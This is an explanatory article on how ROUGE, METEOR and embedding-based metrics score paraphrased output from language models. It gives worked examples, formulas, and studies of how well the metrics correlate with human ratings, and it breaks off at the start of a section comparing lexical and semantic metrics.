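# ROUGE, METEOR and embedding-based metrics: how they score reworded text from language models

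## Scoring a generated text against a reference

An automatic metric for generated text is a program that compares a machine's text, the *candidate*, with a text a person wrote for the same purpose, the *reference*, and returns a number. Researchers use such metrics on summaries, translations, image captions and answers to open questions, where many wordings would be acceptable and nobody can simply mark an output right or wrong. ROUGE (2004) and METEOR (2005) score a candidate mostly by the words it shares with the reference. This is a problem when scoring language models, which can convey the reference's content in different words. BERTScore, MoverScore and SciBERTScore instead compare numerical representations of words, and researchers often use them to check whether word counting has missed something.

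Human judgment remains the standard for evaluating all of these metrics, but it is slow to collect. Lin's *ROUGE*, the paper that introduced the metric, estimates that even a simple large-scale manual evaluation of summaries would take over 3,000 hours. Two years earlier, *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, noted that human evaluation of machine translation could take weeks or months, while developers who changed their systems daily needed results sooner. The BLEU metric assumes that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and ROUGE applies the same idea to summaries. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that human evaluators typically rate a sample of 30 to 100 summaries, and that this method is more trustworthy than automatic scoring but still too laborious to use while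 a model is under development.

### Counting shared words

Word-counting metrics compare *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words. "The cat is on the mat" contains six unigrams (single words) and five bigrams (pairs of adjacent words: "the cat", "cat is", "is on", "on the", "the mat"). Longer n-grams capture more of the word order, but to match them the candidate must follow the reference's exact phrasing more closely.

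*Precision* is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. A bad candidate can easily score well on either one alone. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that repeats the word "the" seven times. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", all seven words have a match, so a naive precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore matches each word of the reference at most once. Since "the" occurs twice in the reference, the precision drops to 2/7.

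The second candidate is just "of the". One of its references is a sentence of 16 words that ends in "the directions of the party". Both words of the candidate occur there, so precision is a perfect 2/2, while recall is only 2/16, or 0.125. *F1* combines the two figures in a way that punishes imbalance:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for "of the" is 2 × 1 × 0.125 / 1.125, or about 0.22, whereas a plain average would be 0.56. BLEU is based on precision. ROUGE began as a recall measure, but many papers now report it as F1. Some papers print scores between 0 and 1 and others multiply them by 100, so 0.22 and 22 can be the same result.

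### Overlap with the source and overlap with the reference

Summarization involves a third text besides the summary and its reference, the *source* document being condensed. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) calls a summarization method *extractive* if it assembles the summary entirely from passages of the source, usually whole sentences, and *abstractive* if it may produce words and phrases that the source does not contain. In practice this is a matter of degree, and researchers usually measure it by the share of the summary's n-grams that are absent from the source, called *novel* n-grams.

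Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, used this measure to describe XSum, their collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. About 36% of the words and 83% of the bigrams in those human-written summaries do not occur in the article. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, another standard collection, the figures are about 17% and 54%. The bigram figures are higher because a word from the article forms a new bigram when it appears next to a different word.

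Novel wording can also be wrong. In the study by See and colleagues, one early model summarized an article in which Nigeria's new president was confident of thwarting criminals. In the model's summary, the president's administration was confident that it could "destabilize nigeria's economy".

Researchers normally compute a ROUGE score from only the candidate and the reference, whereas novelty depends on the candidate and the source. People often confuse the two, but a low ROUGE score is not reliable evidence that a model paraphrases, nor is a high one reliable evidence that it copies. In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) ran a version of the summarization model BART on 50 articles from XSum and 50 from the CNN and Daily Mail collection. In both sets, about 97% of the words in BART's summaries came straight from the article,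 but its ROUGE-1 score (ROUGE on single words) was 0.39 on CNN and Daily Mail and 0.20 on XSum. The XSum references were worded less like the articles, so copied sentences matched them less often.

The two kinds of overlap can rank the same writers in opposite orders. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open-weight language models write very short summaries of some 35,600 scientific abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine. Researchers had already summarized the same papers in annotated bibliographies. Lyu and Ke scored every summary against both a researcher's summary and the abstract itself. When a paper had several human summaries, they also scored one against another.

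| Writer | Words absent from the abstract | ROUGE-1 against a human summary | ROUGE-1 against the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 46% | 0.273 | 0.141 |
| Gemma 3 | 35% | 0.263 | 0.193 |
| Llama 4 | 40% | 0.246 | 0.188 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 0.238 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 | 38% | 0.227 | 0.250 |
| gpt-oss | 39% | 0.223 | 0.344 |

The human summaries, the most abstractive in this comparison, have the highest ROUGE scores against the human references and the lowest against the abstracts. The gpt-oss summaries show the reverse. Some of the gap in the last column probably comes from length. The gpt-oss summaries averaged 62 words and the human ones 25, and a longer summary has higher recall against an abstract of about 190 words. That would also explain how gpt-oss could use more novel words than Gemma 3 and still overlap more with the abstract, since the share of novel words is in effect one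 minus precision against the source and doesn't account for recall. The human writers may also have drawn on the full papers, which the models never saw.

### Comparing words by meaning

Counting shared words, against either text, treats a synonym and an unrelated word alike. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, illustrate the trouble with one reference and two candidates:

- Reference: "people like foreign cars"
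- Candidate with the same meaning: "consumers prefer imported cars"
- Candidate with a different meaning: "people like visiting places abroad"

"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". A reader would judge "consumers prefer imported cars" closer in meaning than "people like visiting places abroad", though the first shares only "cars" with the reference and the second shares "people like". To score the first candidate higher, a metric has to match "prefer" with "like" and "imported" with "foreign". It also has to avoid giving too much credit for "abroad", which is close in meaning to "foreign" too.

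Embedding-based metrics try to score reworded text using vectors. An *embedding* is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model learns to assign to a word from large amounts of text, so that words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. Older methods such as word2vec stored one vector for each word, even if the word had several senses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with two sentences, one about going to the bank to withdraw money and one about a swimmer on a river bank. A single vector for "bank" has to blend the two senses. Newer models such as BERT process the whole sentence and compute a *contextual embedding* for "bank" from the words around it, so the same word gets a different vector in each sentence.

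The usual way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. For vectors u and v the formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), the top line is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and each vector has length √5, so the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1 because they point in the same direction, although the second is twice as long. Vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite ones score −1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. A metric that uses this similarity can give "imported" partial credit for "foreign",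 where counting exact word matches would give none. Papers often call such metrics "semantic" because they aim to compare meaning, but the name doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Testing a metric against human ratings

Since a metric stands in for human readers, the natural test is whether its scores correlate with theirs. Studies ask readers to rate different things. Lin used ratings of how much of a human summary's content the candidate covered. Many later studies ask for 1-to-5 ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For reworded text, the important quality is *semantic adequacy*, meaning how well the candidate conveys the content it should, whatever its wording. Fluency ratings provide little information about semantic adequacy.

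Researchers then correlate the metric's scores with the human ones. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) uses two common coefficients. Pearson's measures how nearly the two sets of scores fall on a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rankings. Both run from −1 to 1.

The correlation between a metric's scores and human scores can be measured at two levels. For *instance-level* correlation (also "summary-level" or "segment-level"), *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric* (2020) takes several systems' summaries of one document, correlates the metric's scores with the human scores, and averages the result over all documents. For *system-level* correlation, each system gets an average score from the metric and another from the human judges, and the correlation is between those averages. An invented example with three systems and two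 documents shows the difference. Each cell gives the human score first and the metric's score second.

| System | Document 1 | Document 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 0.20 | 2 / 0.30 | 2 / 0.25 |
| B | 3 / 0.50 | 3 / 0.10 | 3 / 0.30 |
| C | 4 / 0.40 | 4 / 0.50 | 4 / 0.45 |

The metric's average scores rank the systems in the same order as the readers' averages (C, then B, then A), so the system-level Spearman correlation is 1. Within each document, the metric reverses one pair of systems, so the instance-level correlation is only 0.5. A developer could rely on this metric to choose between systems, but not to filter out individual bad summaries.

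System-level correlations also depend on which systems are compared, because systems that are far apart are easy to rank. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, calculated the correlation using only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by the small margins common in practice. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment on these pairs was close to 0.

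### What counts as understatement

Zhang and colleagues call it "performance underestimation" when a metric penalizes a correct phrase because its wording differs from the reference. In a stricter, testable version of this idea, a metric *understates* a reworded text when it scores that text lower than a less reworded one that people judge equally good. Rewording here means distance from the reference's wording, since the score doesn't use the source.

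Understatement is hard to establish because the texts being compared must be equally good. To test for it with the sentences about cars, one would ask readers to rate "consumers prefer imported cars" and a closer paraphrase, such as "people like imported cars". If the readers rated them the same and the metric did not, the difference between the metric's two scores would be the understatement. The sentence about visiting places abroad tests for a more serious fault than deducting a few points for style. It is a worse candidate, so a metric that scores it higher has ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

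A low score may understate a text's quality, because good human writing gets low scores too. Papineni and colleagues report that a human translator scored 0.26 on BLEU's scale of 0 to 1 against two reference translations, and 0.35 against four. *References Matter* (2025) scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same documents. The average scores on three datasets were between about 25 and 29 out of 100 for ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts have in common. A language model that scores 27 may be writing as well as those people did. Part of the shortfall may also reflect a real difference in content, because two people who summarize the same article can choose different facts.

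A metric can correlate weakly with human ratings for reasons other than rewording. Human ratings are noisy, systems can be too similar to separate, and a metric can score bad texts too high as well as good ones too low. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) found that commonly reported metrics generally failed to rank systems as people did. That is a good reason to distrust those rankings, but it doesn't show whether rewording contributed to the disagreement.

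A metric can also understate the quality of reworded text while correlating strongly with human ratings. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that BLEU would penalize the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if every reference happened to read "economy of East Asia". They expected such penalties to cancel out when systems are compared, since the metric treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles. This argument holds as long as the systems depart from the references to a similar degree. If every system loses the same five points for its wording, neither the ranking nor the correlation with human ratings changes. But a system that rewords much more than the others loses more points than they do.

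## ROUGE: counting shared words and word sequences

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 as a software package for scoring news summaries. It includes several metrics that differ in what they count. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that ROUGE and BLEU remained primary metrics. Researchers typically reported newer semantic metrics alongside these two rather than replacing them.

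### ROUGE-N: shared words and phrases

ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams of length N, so ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. Lin defined it as recall:

ROUGE-N recall = Σ min(count of g in the candidate, count of g in the reference) / Σ count of g in the reference

Both sums run over the distinct n-grams g in the reference. Taking the smaller count, known as clipping, prevents a word in the reference from being matched twice, as in BLEU. The candidate that repeats "the" seven times therefore has a ROUGE-1 recall of 2/6 and an F1 of 0.31 against "The cat is on the mat".

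### ROUGE-L, ROUGE-W and ROUGE-S: shared order

ROUGE-L depends on the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Other words may stand in between. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words,

R = LCS / m  P = LCS / n  ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary F1. A very large β leaves only recall.

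Lin shows how ROUGE-L differs from ROUGE-2 with the reference "police killed the gunman" and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one bigram with the reference, "the gunman", so both get the same ROUGE-2 score. The correct candidate's longest common subsequence (LCS) with the reference is "police the gunman", three words out of four, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.75. The candidate in which the gunman does the killing has an LCS of two words and scores 0.5. But "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, because the LCS can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

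ROUGE-W gives extra credit for consecutive matches. In one version, a run of k matching words earns k² points instead of k, and a square root at the end brings the score back to the usual scale. For example, if each letter is a word and the reference is A B C D E F G, the candidates A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D both have an LCS of four words and a ROUGE-L of 0.57. ROUGE-W also gives the first candidate 0.57, but it gives the second 0.29 because its matching words are scattered.

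ROUGE-S counts *skip-bigrams*, pairs of words in their sentence order with any gap between them. A four-word sentence such as the reference "police killed the gunman" has six. "The gunman police killed" shares two of them and scores 0.33, while "the gunman kill police" shares one and scores 0.17. The number in a name such as ROUGE-S4 is the limit on how far apart the two words may be. ROUGE-SU also counts single words, so a sentence with all the right words in reverse order still gets some credit.

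### The running example

In the example about cars, the reference "people like foreign cars" and the rewording "consumers prefer imported cars" each have four words and share only "cars". Precision and recall are both 1/4, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.25. The two sentences share no bigrams, so ROUGE-2 is 0. The LCS is the single word "cars", so ROUGE-L is also 0.25.

"People like visiting places abroad" has five words, two of which match. Precision is 2/5 and recall 2/4, so

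ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44

This candidate has four bigrams and the reference has three, and they share one, "people like". Precision is therefore 1/4 and recall is 1/3, which gives a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.29. The longest common subsequence is also "people like", so ROUGE-L has the same precision and recall as ROUGE-1 and comes to 0.44. The table also includes ROUGE-S and a third candidate, which contradicts the reference.

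| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| people do not like foreign cars | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The only correct candidate scores lowest on every ROUGE variant. The contradiction scores highest because it contains all the reference's words in the right order. Adding "do not" lowers its precision somewhat, just as adding two harmless words would.

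ROUGE-1 measures shared words, ROUGE-2 shared two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L shared word order. Lin (2004) said that n-grams longer than one word estimate a summary's fluency, but they only credit phrases that appear in the reference. For example, "Consumers prefer imported cars" is fluent and still scores zero on ROUGE-2 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

None of the variants accounts for which words carry the meaning. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares the reference "The weather is cold today" with "It is freezing today". The shared words are "is" and "today", so ROUGE-1 recall is 0.4 and ROUGE-L is about 0.44. "It is boiling today" would get the same scores. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police killed a gunman" and "police killed the hostage" both have a ROUGE-1 of 0.75. ROUGE-2 is higher for the hostage sentence, at 0.67 compared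 with 0.33, because that sentence also matches the bigram "killed the".

### From recall to F1, and from one reference to several

Recall was enough at first because the summaries had a fixed length, such as 100 words. Without a limit, a system can raise its recall by writing more. "People like visiting places abroad and buying foreign cars" contains all four words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1. But those four are out of nine words in total, so its precision is 4/9 and its F1 is 0.62.

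Lin (2005) explains in *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* that the software had begun reporting precision and an F-measure alongside recall, because they help when summary length is not enforced. By default, the F-measure weights precision and recall equally, making it F1. Recall remained the figure to use for comparisons with older results.

A candidate may also have several references. If it scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 against three of them, the average is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.7. Lin described a third way to combine the scores, *jackknifing*, which leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score among the rest and averages the results. Here the best scores are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, so the final score is 0.57. Jackknifing was meant to allow a fair comparison between systems and people. A human summary can only be scored against the other human summaries, so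 a system's summary should also be scored against one fewer reference at a time.

According to Lin's 2005 notes, versions of the software before 1.5 used the average, and later versions offer a choice. Lin recommends the maximum for translation, where matching one correct translation is enough, and the average for summaries, because several quite different summaries can be equally good. The choice matters a lot for a reworded candidate, because one reference with similar wording is enough for a high score under the maximum, while under the average the other references lower it.

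### Lin's tests against human judgment

Lin tested ROUGE on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a regular comparison of summarization systems sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Lin's *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004) describes how human assessors scored the summaries. For each sentence or clause in a human-written summary, an assessor marked the parts of the system's summary that shared its content and estimated how much of that content they expressed. Like ROUGE, the resulting *coverage score* measures recall, but it compares content instead of words, so an assessor could give full credit to a paraphrase.

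Lin then correlated each system's average ROUGE score with its average coverage score. These are the Pearson correlations for ROUGE with one reference per summary and no special treatment of the words:

| Task and year | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
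| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The results are impressive for single articles but much less so for groups of articles. With 14 systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so two of the three figures for 2001 in the fourth row could be due to chance. Lin suspected that the assessors had judged too few summaries. Each system had only about 30 in the multi-article tasks of 2001 and 2003, compared with 149 to 624 in the single-article tasks. Individual judgments were noisy, and assessors who saw the same pair of texts again in the single-article task agreed with their own earlier rating about 82% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of summaries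 removes most of that noise.

All of these are system-level correlations, and they come from a period when summarizers mostly copied sentences. *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries* (Hong, Conroy and colleagues, 2014) collects the output of twelve systems for the DUC 2004 articles, including that year's best official entry, CLASSY 04. All twelve were extractive, though a few deleted phrases from the sentences they selected. If the systems in Lin's tests worked similarly, they differed mainly in which sentences they chose and hardly at all in how much they reworded them. The high correlations are therefore little evidence that ROUGE can fairly compare a system that copies with a language model that paraphrases.

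Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, objected to the human coverage scores used to test ROUGE. These scores are recall-based, so they may favor recall-based metrics, and a summary's score would not change if its sentences were shuffled. Graham averaged the coverage scores from DUC 2004 with assessors' ratings of linguistic quality and tested 192 versions of ROUGE against the result. The versions combine eight ways of counting with the options for stemming, stop words, precision or recall or F-score, and mean or median.

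The 192 versions' correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.79. The best version was ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and without stop words. ROUGE-2 recall with stemming and with stop words, which earlier work had recommended, reached 0.71. BLEU, which was designed for translation, reached 0.80. Luck partly explains which version came first, and Graham cautions that many of the differences are small. But the range is wide enough that saying ROUGE correlates with human judgment means little without giving the version and settings.

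### How settings and software change the score

*Stemming* reduces words to a common stem, so that "killed" matches "kill". With stemming, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both get a perfect ROUGE-1 score against "police killed the gunman". Stemming does not match "imported" with "foreign", because they have no stem in common. In Lin's tests on single articles, stemming barely changed the correlations.

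*Stop words* are very common words such as "the" and "of", and removing them before the comparison had larger effects. It raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.48 to 0.86 for the 2001 summaries of several articles, but lowered it from 0.96 to 0.90 for the ten-word summaries, which have few words left to compare. Some stop-word lists include "like". Removing that word from the running example would eliminate the wrong candidate's lead in ROUGE-1, because the first two candidates would each have one match and score 0.29.

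Sentence splitting affects ROUGE-L. For summaries of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts the words matched in any comparison. Other software may treat the entire summary as one sequence. Suppose the reference is "Police killed the gunman. Two officers were hurt." and the candidate has the same two sentences in the opposite order. All eight words match when the sentences are compared separately, so ROUGE-L is 1. If each summary is treated as one sequence, only four words can match in order, and ROUGE-L is 0.5.

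Packages also differ in their defaults. Lin's package averages over the references unless the user chooses otherwise, while the *ROUGE Score* documentation for TorchMetrics, a Python library, lists the best match as the default. With the three references above, the same candidate would score 0.4 in Lin's package and 0.7 in TorchMetrics. The Python package *rouge* is independent of the official script and may give slightly different results, according to its developers. Lin's 2005 notes report that a bug in earlier 1.5 versions of the official script left the last item out of every average.

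Some differences are large enough to make a score meaningless. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that the ROUGE program in Hugging Face's evaluation library can return zero or nearly zero for languages in non-Latin scripts, unless the user supplies a *tokenizer*, which divides text into words. *XL-HeadTags* (2024) introduces a scorer for languages without a stemmer or a word tokenizer. It compares fragments of words and covers 104 languages. In some languages, fragments are easier to match than whole words, so scores from the two methods aren't interchangeable.

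ROUGE-2 can also fail on very short answers. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), a common implementation returns zero if either text has fewer than two words, so the answer "Paris" would get zero against the reference "Paris".

Even on English news, ROUGE settings can matter more than the choice of system. Hong and colleagues found CLASSY 04's ROUGE-1 recall on the same DUC 2004 task published as 39.1, 38.3 and 30.8 out of 100. When they scored their twelve systems with identical settings, the best and worst were 4.5 points apart. Length limits contribute to the differences between published scores. The official 2004 limit was 665 bytes, which allowed some systems more words than others, and Hong and colleagues instead cut every summary to 100 words.

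Missing details also make it hard to check how well ROUGE agrees with human ratings. *AllSummedUp* (2025) could not exactly reproduce ROUGE's published correlations on SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by people, because the original paper left out too much about how the scores were calculated.

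## METEOR: matching stems and synonyms as well as words

METEOR (Metric for Evaluation of Translation with Explicit ORdering) can match "killed" with "kill" by stemming, and "foreign" with "alien" by using a list of synonyms. ROUGE with stemming can match only the first pair. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR for machine translation, to fix weaknesses they saw in BLEU. For example, BLEU doesn't measure recall directly, and it accounts for word order only through longer n-grams.

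### The 2005 algorithm

METEOR starts by building an *alignment*, which pairs each word of the candidate with at most one word of the reference. It does this in three stages, and each stage considers only the words that are still unpaired:

1. Exact: "computer" matches "computer".
2. Stem: "computers" matches "computer".
3. Synonym: two words match if they share a synonym set in WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense.

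METEOR then computes precision P and recall R, counting every paired word as a match. The mean of the two gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR uses a penalty to account for word order. To calculate it, METEOR groups the matched words into as few *chunks* as possible, where a chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts.

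penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience" and the candidate is "the president spoke to the audience". All six candidate words match, so P is 1, R is 6/7 and Fmean is 0.87. The matches form two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". The penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or about 0.02, and the final score is 0.85. If no two matched words were neighbors in both texts, there would be as many chunks as matches and the penalty would halve the score. When there are several references, METEOR scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score.

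### The running example

METEOR can only reward "consumers prefer imported cars" for its synonyms if WordNet lists them. Open English Wordnet, an open continuation of the database, groups "foreign" with "strange", "alien" and "extraneous", but not with "imported" or "abroad". Open English Wordnet also groups "prefer" with "choose", "opt" and "favor", but not with "like". That leaves "cars" as the only match, assuming that "consumers" and "people" share no set either. These are the scores against "people like foreign cars", with a fourth candidate added:

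| Candidate | Matches | Chunks | Fmean | Penalty | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 2 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| people do not like foreign cars | 4 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| people like strange cars | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The correct paraphrase scores lowest, as it did on ROUGE, but the gap is wider. The sentence about visiting places abroad scores almost four times as high as the paraphrase, compared with a little under twice as high on ROUGE-1. The chunk penalty causes much of this increase, because it halves the score when only one word matches. Even if WordNet linked "consumers" with "people", the paraphrase would score only 0.25.

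WordNet records that the missing words are related. Sanat's *WordNet* page for "foreign" lists "imported" as "similar to" it, and HyperDic's *prefer* entry gives "like" as the broader term. METEOR uses neither kind of link. Adding these links would cause other problems, because whether two words are interchangeable often depends on the sentence. "Imported" can replace "foreign" before "cars" but not before "accent", and "consumers" can replace "people" here only because the sentence is about products.

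METEOR makes the opposite error with "People like strange cars". It matches "strange" with "foreign" because the words are synonyms when they mean "from another place", even though most readers would take "strange cars" to mean odd ones. Banerjee and Lavie acknowledged that their method does not identify which sense of a word is meant, and called it "a poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm".

### How recall weighting favors long candidates

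Because METEOR weights recall so heavily, leaving a word out costs much more than adding one. The president sentence lost one of seven reference words and scored 0.85. In an example from NLTK's *Sample usage for meteor*, the candidate "The cat was sat on the mat" has one word too many for the reference "The cat sat on the mat", and it scores 0.97. (NLTK is a widely used Python library for language processing.)

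The effect grows with length. Suppose a reference has 25 words and a language model writes 60 words that include all 25. Recall is 1 and precision is 25/60, or 0.42:

F1 = 2 × 0.42 × 1 / (0.42 + 1) = 0.59

Fmean = 10 × 0.42 × 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.42) = 0.88

If another model writes only ten words, all of them in the reference, its F1 is 0.57, almost the same as the long answer's, but its Fmean is 0.43. The chunk penalty usually does little to offset the long answer's advantage. If the long answer's 25 matched words fall into ten chunks, it still scores 0.85, and its METEOR score would drop below its F1 only at 22 chunks.

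METEOR can therefore give a wordy model a higher score than ROUGE F1 does, whether or not the extra words are useful. *YESciEval* (2025) compared language models' answers to scientific questions and found higher METEOR scores when Qwen2.5-72B wrote the candidate answers. The paper suggests that this model wrote longer answers, which gave it more chances to match the reference's words.

### What changed in METEOR 1.5

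Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, describe version 1.5, which adds a fourth way to match, a table of paraphrases. Unlike the synonym list, it can match phrases of several words. The program that builds the table looks for English phrases that translate the same foreign phrase. For English phrases e₁ and e₂ and every foreign phrase f that connects them,

P(e₂ | e₁) = Σ P(f | e₁) × P(e₂ | f)

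For example, suppose "foreign" translates into some German word with probability 0.5, and that word translates back as "imported" with probability 0.04. This route adds 0.02 to the pair's total probability. The table includes a pair only if its total is at least 0.01.

Version 1.5 also distinguishes content words from *function words* such as "the" and "of". For new languages, it treats any word that makes up more than one in a thousand words of the training text as a function word. Precision and recall become weighted counts, and the rest of the formula has adjustable parameters:

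Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

penalty = γ × (chunks / matches)^β

The developers tuned these parameters to agree as closely as possible with human judgments. The 2005 formula is the special case in the middle column:

| Setting | 2005 | Version 1.5, English |
|---|---|---|
| α, the weight on recall | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| β, the exponent in the penalty | 3 | 0.2 |
| γ, the maximum penalty | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weight of content words to function words | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
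| Credit for an exact match | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for a stem match | 1 | 0.6 |
| Credit for a synonym match | 1 | 0.8 |
| Credit for a paraphrase match | none | 0.6 |

The new exponent makes the penalty much larger for ordinary text. Denkowski's manual, *Meteor 1.5*, includes a sample run on about 2,500 translated sentences, with roughly 0.44 chunks per matched word. The penalty in that run is 0.51, which cuts the score from 0.65 to 0.32. The 2005 formula would give a penalty of 0.04.

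The rule for choosing between alignments that match equally many words also changed. The 2005 version chooses the one in which the lines connecting matched words cross least, while version 1.5 chooses the one with the fewest chunks. Take the candidate "on the mat sat the cat" and the reference "The cat sat on the mat". Every word matches, but the two occurrences of "the" can be paired in two ways. The 2005 rule picks the pairing that gives six chunks, so the score is 0.5. The version 1.5 rule picks the pairing that gives three chunks: "on the mat", "sat" and "the cat".

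In the example about cars, whether the correct paraphrase scores higher depends on the entries in the paraphrase table. With every word counted as a content word, version 1.5 gives the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", 0.10 and the wrong candidate, "people like visiting places abroad", 0.23 if the table has none of the pairs. If the table lists "prefer" for "like" and "imported" for "foreign", the correct paraphrase rises to 0.29. But if it also lists "abroad" for "foreign", the wrong candidate rises to 0.28. A bigger table adds both good and bad matches because METEOR applies the same entries in every sentence.

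According to Denkowski's manual, METEOR matches synonyms only in English. It has paraphrase tables for Arabic, Czech, French, German and Spanish. For eleven other languages, it offers only exact and stem matching unless the user builds a paraphrase table.

### Agreement with human ratings

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on English translations of 664 Arabic and 920 Chinese sentences, with four references for each. Two judges rated every translation for adequacy and fluency, and Banerjee and Lavie averaged the ratings into one score. At the system level, METEOR's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.964 on the Chinese data, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Recall alone, counting exact, stem and synonym matches, reached 0.941, so precision and the chunk penalty added little. The comparison covered only seven systems.

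The authors were more interested in single sentences. For each system, they correlated the metric's scores with the human scores across its sentences, and then averaged over systems:

| What the metric used | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR with exact matches only | 0.312 | 0.293 |
| METEOR with exact and stem matches | 0.329 | 0.318 |
| METEOR with exact, stem and synonym matches | 0.347 | 0.331 |
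| Precision alone, with all three kinds of match | 0.287 | 0.286 |
| Recall alone, with all three kinds of match | 0.334 | 0.320 |

Adding synonym matching raised the correlations by only 0.018 and 0.013. The four references probably already contained some of the alternative wordings, so synonyms might help more when there is only one reference. Even at the full metric's correlation of 0.347, its scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the human ratings. This is partly due to noise in the ratings, and the correlations rose to 0.403 and 0.365 when the ratings were adjusted for differences between judges. Fluency also made up half of each human score, so these correlations don't show how well METEOR measures meaning alone.

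Denkowski and Lavie tested METEOR 1.5 against human rankings of translations from 2013. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the metric and the judges ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. For English, tau was 0.214 for METEOR and 0.124 for sentence-level BLEU. Ignoring ties, this means METEOR agreed with the judges on about 61% of pairs and BLEU on about 56%. For Russian, which was not used in tuning, tau was 0.128 for METEOR and 0.068 for BLEU. METEOR was clearly better than BLEU, but its scores for individual sentences still matched the human rankings only weakly.

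### Lexical or semantic?

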